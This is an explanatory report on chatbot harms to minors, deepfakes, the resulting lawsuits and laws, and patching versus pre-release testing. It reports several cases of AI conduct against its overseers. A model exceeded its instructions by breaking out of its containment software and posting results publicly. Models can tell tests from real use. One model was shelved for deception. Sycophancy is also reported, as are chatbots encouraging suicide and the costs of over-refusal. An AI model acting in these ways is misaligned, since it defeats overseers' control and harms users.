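Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed on 21 May 2025. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true. Conway therefore decided that Garcia could win if she proved her allegations, not that Character.AI had caused her son's death.

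The defendants' main arguments were that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech from the chatbots.

Judge Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. In his commentary *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls this clearly wrong because he considers stringing words together to be speech.

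Goldman is probably right about that, but calling the output speech wouldn't settle the case, because the law allows liability for some speech. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court held that the state could punish someone for using words to assist a suicide, but not for merely encouraging or advising one. By that standard, allegations that ChatGPT gave Raine practical help are stronger than allegations that it persuaded Mathias Habib that life was suffering. But the Minnesota ruling concerned a criminal law and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

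Conway also held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her examples of defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Goldman argues that this distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

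The distinction is clearer for some guardrails than for others. A jury can judge a missing age check or parental alert without reading the chatbot's replies. But poor safety training shows only in what the chatbot writes, so a claim about it is also a claim about expression. Conway's approach therefore makes it easiest to sue over missing safeguards outside the model.

Goldman also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision doesn't establish that a state could require age checks for a general-purpose chatbot.

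Google remained in the case because Garcia alleged that it had helped build the model behind Character.AI, which could make it a component manufacturer. Goldman warns that this theory could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what another company's app does with it. The same theory might help the three Tennessee teenagers who blame an app that relied on xAI's model.

Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that opposed the ruling. In January 2026, before Garcia's case went to trial, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle it and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The other suits were in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the companies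 didn't disclose the terms in court, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave both sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports.

Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to. *AI Product Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, describes how families in later suits present bad replies as faults in a chatbot's design, which fits her approach.

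### Platform immunity, misuse and breach of terms

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects an online service from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts something harmful on a forum, people generally can't sue the forum over it. This rule fits chatbot replies badly because the company's own model writes them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover generative AI, though their opinion doesn't bind a court. X has a better claim to immunity for pictures users upload than for pictures Grok generates and posts from its own account.

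In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI argued that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm in whole or in part. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm.

This defence is hard to establish in California. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, so it had foreseen such requests. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts, which weakens any argument that relies on a 16-year-old's acceptance of terms. A jury could still reduce the damages if it found Raine partly at fault.

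### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined 12 suits from four California counties into a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the questions the cases share, but each family still has to prove its own claims. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order paused every case, including the Raines' older one, until the court assigned a trial judge.

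The number of suits has since grown quickly. Carrier's lawyers counted 18 in June. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen by late July and said the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33 on 1 December. That number comes from a single local outlet, but it is plausible given the earlier counts and the new suits in October.

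The total includes many cases that don't involve minors or suicide. Some plaintiffs are adults who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law reports that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October, say they developed psychosis and are now recovering.

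Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. If Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence, which would require proving that OpenAI was careless. Trials may be far off, since the court was still planning the litigation in July and Swift reports that it could last for years.

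Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a related federal suit over a murder-suicide, although OpenAI said it was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He ruled only on whether both cases could continue, not on whether ChatGPT was defective.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. A mother and her two children made a similar claim about data in a proposed class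 action on 13 October.

State consumer-protection law generally lets an attorney general win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. As evidence, the states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, guardrails that users can easily get around, and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

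Lawsuits like these give developers a reason to check their safety claims, but also to make fewer of them, because a company that publishes no test scores has fewer statements to defend in court. A law requiring companies to publish test scores would remove that advantage.

### Lawsuits and inquiries over Grok

The Democratic attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Several people whose images Grok allegedly altered had already sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas.

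A survivor of child abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her abuse to generate new images. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used image hashes to identify AI-generated pictures of her on X. Her lawyer told the Guardian, in an article republished by the Irish Examiner, that in many cases involving AI nobody can prove the child pictured is real. The hashes could provide that proof in this case.

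xAI has also gone to court to put the responsibility on users. In its July 2026 suit against a user, the company relies on its terms of service and wants damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In late August it sued two users facing criminal charges, asking them to pay the costs of suits their alleged victims had brought against xAI.

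A user's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the developer, because a court can hold both responsible. Individual defendants are unlikely to be able to pay a large settlement, so xAI's suits against users may be more useful as support for its claim that users are to blame than as a source of money. Stanciuc notes that xAI is defending other cases that make the opposite argument, including one in the London High Court about whether a developer is liable for what its users make.

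Regulators began investigating soon after Grok's images spread in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January. California also sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. None of these steps was a finding that either company had broken the law.

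Pressure on X may have worked faster than the formal process. X announced its block on editing pictures of real people two days after Ofcom acted and on the same day California did. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok by then, so the change can't be attributed to any one regulator.

### Using a patch as evidence of an earlier fault

If a developer makes a chatbot safer after a death, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the family from using that change in federal court to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The family may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes that.

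California's narrower rule excludes later fixes as proof of negligence, but the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore also affects what evidence a jury may see. If it is a product, the Raines may be able to present the parental controls, routing and retrained model that OpenAI introduced in the months after their son's death. If it is a service, they could probably use those changes only for a limited purpose. For example, if OpenAI said that alerting parents hadn't been feasible in April 2025, the family could answer that the company was doing so by the end of September.

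The rules also protect only measures taken after the harm. OpenAI made its late 2025 changes after Raine died but before Habib did, so the rules wouldn't stop Habib's family from using those changes to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI could use the same changes to argue that it had taken care.

In *Ault* the court doubted supporters' claim that companies would be slower to fix dangerous products without the exclusion. It reasoned that a mass producer that leaves a fault in place risks many more injuries and lawsuits. This reasoning seems even stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, which its developer can update without a recall.

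The rules of evidence probably discourage developers from discussing a failure openly more than from fixing it. Courts often admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong as evidence, even when they exclude the fix that followed. A developer therefore has a legal reason to fix a fault quickly and say little about its cause.

A patch also doesn't cancel liability for earlier harm. OpenAI responded to Carrier's suit by saying that the version her daughter used was no longer available. That could weaken her request for an order about ChatGPT's future behaviour, but it doesn't answer her claim for damages.

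### What the statutes demand

The main laws differ in whether they require a safeguard in advance or a response afterwards:

| Law | Main demand | When it acts | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Detect suicidal messages and refer users to help | Before harm | November 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | The same, with extra protection for known minors | Before harm | January 2026 | Injured users can sue |
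| California's AB 1043 | Devices and app stores send apps an age range | Before harm | From January 2027 | Attorney general |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | After harm | May 2026 for platforms | Federal Trade Commission |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and to children | Before and after | Main duties since 2025 | Ofcom, up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
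| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms assess risks before adding critical features | Before harm | 2023 for the first large platforms | European Commission, up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Crisis protocols and disclosure

New York requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The companies must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

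California's SB 243 requires companies to have a similar protocol and publish it. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. An injured user can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

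The extra protection depends on what the company knows about a user's age, so a false birthdate can defeat it. The reminders are also infrequent. Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March 2025, so he would have seen one reminder on a typical day, and only if he had used it continuously.

From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These reports will be the first regular public data of their kind from the companies covered, but like the hotline figures described earlier, they won't show whether anyone got help.

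Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in spring 2026, and both take effect in January 2027. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Age limits and age checks

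From January 2027, California's AB 1043 will require whoever sets up a phone or computer to give the user's age or birthdate, and apps will receive an age range. This would make it harder for a chatbot developer to claim that it didn't know a user was 14, although the law doesn't require proof of age.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further by banning AI companions for minors and requiring chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Such a ban would prevent some harm, but it would also raise the privacy and access problems described earlier and would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

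### Removing images after a complaint

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, the law has required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies.

This duty would have done little about the images Grok posted in January, even if it had been in force. The Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, which excludes most pictures of people in bikinis or underwear. The person pictured, or someone acting for them, must also find and report the image, and thousands of people may have seen it by then. The Act is more useful against an explicit picture that classmates keep sharing than against a tool that produces thousands of pictures an hour.

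### Bans on nudification

Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026. That offence applies to users, and the British government said in January that it would also target suppliers by banning nudification tools through the Crime and Policing Bill, which has since become law. Ministers often bring an offence into force months after Parliament passes it, as they did with the ban on models adapted to produce child sexual abuse material.

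EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the practices banned by the AI Act. The ban was due to start on 2 December 2026, too recently for any enforcement.

A ban is easiest to apply to an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photos. Grok can also draw cartoons and edit ordinary photos, so a regulator has to decide how weak a general tool's safeguards must be before the ban applies. That decision requires evidence about failure rates, which the companies rarely publish.

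### Assessing risk before release

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a safety check before a feature like Grok's photo editor goes live. The largest platforms must assess serious risks every year, and before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok. X could be found in breach even if every image had since disappeared, because the breach would be failing to assess the risks.

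Britain's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, including before a significant change to a service, but it was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom said in February 2026 that the Act's scope prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. That month, the government promised to extend the illegal-content rules to all chatbots.

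California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so suicides linked to separate conversations wouldn't qualify, however many there were.

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. The test results described earlier suggest it would have had that effect, since every major chatbot has produced some harmful replies about self-harm. A workable rule would probably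 have to set an acceptable failure rate and specify how to measure it.

Congress could strengthen liability instead of setting a safety standard. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. For future claims, this would settle the main legal dispute in the San Francisco cases. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. He also asked for a bill to override many of them, but said it should leave state child-safety protections in place.

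## Fixing faults after release and testing before it

Few laws require developers to prove that a chatbot is safe for children before releasing it, so developers decide how much to test. Many of the safeguards they have added since 2024 came only after a failure became public.

### The argument for fixing after release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) defends this approach, concluding that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which only OpenAI staff could use. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to contain it, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access,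 turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task. It then restored limited access.

This argument partly relies on the premise, which is correct, that some failures are too rare to find in advance. If a chatbot gives a catastrophic answer once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. A service with a billion weekly users would produce 100 such answers a week even if each user had only one conversation. But most of the failures described so far were not that rare, since outside testers found them within a few dozen prompts.

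Another premise is that laboratory tests never match real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked a model to tell tests from real conversations. It recognised at least 98.9% of the tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A chatbot that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use.

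The best answer comes from the same researchers, who work at OpenAI. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a message from the user and had a newer model write the next reply. When the rate of a fault later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. OpenAI's older tests on difficult conversations were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covers only nine kinds of prohibited content over a few releases, so both percentages rest on few cases.

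The method also underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21. It grades a single reply, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over the following weeks. It also needs past conversations, which don't exist for a new feature such as Grok's one-click photo editor.

The third premise is that developers can correct software quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on a Friday in April 2025. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

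That speed depended on having a better version to return to and on controlling the software, which a developer can no longer do once people download a model. Sam Altman gave this reason for delaying OpenAI's downloadable model in July 2025, telling users that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", AI News reports. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) Even a quick fix can be too slow for a heavily used feature. At the rate estimated for Grok in early January, three days of use would have produced about 6,300 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

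In OpenAI's July example, a limited group of employees used the model under close monitoring, and the company could cut off access at any time. This is a good argument for releasing a product to a small, monitored group first, but developers often draw a broader conclusion. The example gives much weaker support for releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people, some of them children who have lied about their age, and waiting for complaints.

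### The argument against it

The most obvious objection is that a patch can't help the people already harmed. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) quoted Altman as recommending the release of AI systems to get "feedback while the stakes are relatively low", and asked, "low stakes for who?" According to Raine, Altman made the recommendation on the day Raine's son Adam died.

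Developers can argue that delaying a release can also harm people, since some users say a chatbot kept them from suicide. That is some reason to release a chatbot, but little reason to include a dangerous capability in it, because a chatbot can comfort a lonely teenager without being able to help them plan their death.

Patches also tend to be tailored to the case that prompted them. In March 2023 the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. Eliza reportedly encouraged suicidal thoughts connected with his fear of climate change, and his widow believes he would otherwise be alive, according to the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023). A Vice article in the AI Incident Database says the company behind the app responded by showing a helpful message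 underneath conversations about unsafe subjects. But Futurism's *Appalling Tragedy* reports that Vice soon found Eliza still gave harmful answers.

A narrow patch can still be useful. IBTimes UK reports that researchers told Wired the filters added to Grok since January 2026 seem to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, even though users found ways to make other sexualised images.

Later versions of a model can undo a patch. Developers can catch this before release by keeping every old failure in their tests, but testing prevents regressions only if a bad result can stop a release. When OpenAI's self-harm scores fell in August 2026, the company caught the decline in testing and released the model anyway.

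Critics also say that companies act when publicity forces them to. Character.AI announced its first pop-up in the week of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, and OpenAI admitted its weakness in long conversations on the day the Raines sued. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Aaj TV, says xAI first answered reports about sexualised images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". A company may even benefit from publicity about a failure. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

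Companies often can't fix a fault until someone outside reports it, but whether this excuses them depends on what they already knew. Developers do sometimes act without a scandal, as when OpenAI paused its long-running model before the public had access to it.

### What developers could have known

Four years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the French firm Nabla tested a medical chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) reported that when a mock patient asked whether to kill themselves, the chatbot said they should. The Belgian death was public eight months before Juliana Peralta died and more than a year before GPT-4o was released.

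These cases involved weaker models with much less safety training, and the man in Belgium was an adult. Developers couldn't learn from them how often a newer chatbot would fail, or that its protection would weaken over months. But the cases showed that a chatbot could encourage suicide and that a person could become deeply involved with one. Even the slow drift alleged in the case of Mathias Habib resembles the Belgian case, with Stoic philosophy in place of climate change.

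The flattery in the GPT-4o update was partly foreseeable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was "the wrong call".

The case is clearest for Grok. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and child-protection groups warned in 2024 about services that did this to pictures of children. In August 2025, 15 organisations noted in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) that Grok's "Spicy" option was not available for real photographs uploaded by users. They wrote that removing this limit "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Four months later, X introduced a photo editor, which was a different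 feature but had the effect they described.

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could make sexual images of children, Siddiqui and colleagues report, citing two people familiar with the matter. A person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement in January that hostile prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, and that in such cases "we fix the bug immediately".

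The warning about Grok would have been easy to check, even allowing for hindsight, which can make any failure look obvious because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. An employee could have uploaded a clothed photograph of themselves and asked for a sexualised version, as Reuters' reporters later did.

### How other industries fix faults after release

Carmakers, drug companies and airlines also discover faults after release. In the United States, they have to tell someone:

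| Product | What the law requires | Who can check or order the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | The maker reports a safety defect within five working days | The road safety regulator |
| Medicines | The company reports serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Airliners | The operator reports accidents and certain serious incidents immediately | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
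| Chatbots | No general duty to report deaths or self-harm | Usually only the developer |

Drug monitoring exists because trials miss rare harms, which is the same problem OpenAI describes. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients. But a drug company must complete those trials and get approval before it sells the drug. A chatbot changes every few weeks, so approving each version this way would be impractical.

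The rules for cars are a closer model, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes when a defect appears. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and corrected their driver-assistance software over the internet, much as a chatbot developer would. Crashes continued, so four months later the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. No American agency routinely checks whether fixes to chatbots work.

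The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of keeping a product in use while engineers prepare a fix. After one crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the model while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crashed in March 2019. Regulators then grounded the model, and the FAA tested the changes before letting it fly again 20 months later.

Aviation has also reduced the legal risk of admitting mistakes. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A separate board investigates accidents, and federal law bars its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. Chatbot developers have no equivalent protections, which gives them more reason to say little about the cause of a failure.

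Public records of chatbot failures depend mostly on journalists. The OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database both work from news reports, so a death that no reporter hears about is unlikely to appear in either. The Raines found their son's chatbot conversations about a week after he died, while searching his phone for signs of bullying. The EU has done the most to address this problem. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, to the European Commission. But the reports don't have to be public, and many companion apps run on smaller models that the requirement doesn't cover.

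### Safety by design

Child-protection groups want developers to prevent more of these failures. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), published by the nonprofit Thorn, defines safety by design as considering how to minimise harm throughout a product's design, development and release, instead of "retrofitting safeguards after an issue has occurred".

Thorn divides the work into development, release and maintenance. During development, a company should filter the training data, as described earlier, and test the model repeatedly within the law. It should release the model only after evaluating it for child safety, perhaps starting with a few users. After release, it should maintain the safeguards as people find new ways to misuse the model. Under safety by design, patches therefore supplement work the developer has already done.

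Thorn lists 11 companies that have committed to these principles, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. xAI is not on the list, and its chatbot made most of the sexualised edits that Reuters requested in January. Chatbots from three of the signatories refused the same requests. This is consistent with the commitments having an effect, although companies that were already careful may have been more willing to sign.

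The commitments are voluntary and give companies a lot of discretion. Meta (2024) promised to follow the principles "as appropriate". Sixteen months later, Reuters reported that Meta's written rules still permitted romantic conversations between its chatbots and children. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises yearly progress reports, which outsiders can check. Thorn has since written a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and argues that such technical standards make independent audits possible. The principles concern sexual harm to children, so a company could follow all of them and still release a chatbot that responds badly to suicidal teenagers.

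### Releases that OpenAI withheld or delayed

Developers sometimes hold a product back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. In August OpenAI had slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

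These decisions show that a leading developer can delay a valuable product when a test result worries it enough. Neither decision concerned children or self-harm. OpenAI's shelved adult mode comes closest, because the objections to it included the possible exposure of minors (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower self-harm score, having seen no matching decline in real use. This suggests that stronger evidence is needed to block a launch over a decline in self-harm scores than over deception.

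### What overcorrection costs

A developer under public pressure may also block too much. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but a hastily added filter can bring them back, especially on health questions. A teenager asking about contraception or a parent asking about signs of self-harm uses many of the same words as someone the filter should stop.

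Guardrails also have drawbacks for adults, including those whom age prediction does not mistake for children. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems.

A chatbot's refusal to talk about suicide does the most harm to distressed users, who may have nobody else to turn to. Similarly, a drug warning based on real evidence may have left some teenagers without treatment. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that adolescents' use of the drugs then fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend, while one indirect measure of suicide attempts rose by 22%. Deaths by suicide didn't change, and other researchers dispute the measure.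 A chatbot developer can reduce the risk of leaving distressed users without help by withholding only the dangerous instructions and letting the chatbot continue to talk about suicide.

### Five criteria for an adequate fix

These arguments suggest five ways to judge a patch:

| Criterion | What to measure | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Days from the first harmful output until the developer notices | Days from the first news report |
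| Coverage beyond the reported case | Failures with reworded requests, in long conversations and in every app that uses the model | The original request no longer works |
| Durability across versions | The same test on every later version, compared with the first patched one | A comparison with the last version only |
| Outside confirmation | Results from independent testers with access to the finished product | The developer's own score |
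| Cost to legitimate use | Harmless requests refused and adults wrongly restricted, before and after | A lack of complaints |

An automated flag shouldn't count as detection unless it leads someone to act. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages from December 2024, eight months before the company publicly acknowledged the problem. To test coverage and durability, testers need to keep some prompts secret from the developer. They also need enough cases, because an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", as OpenAI notes about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

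No developer can meet all five on the first day. A new threshold or a blocked phrase may stop the worst harm within hours, but proving that the fix is broad and lasting takes weeks or months. A quick patch is a reasonable first response if the developer keeps the feature off or restricted until someone else has confirmed that the fix works.
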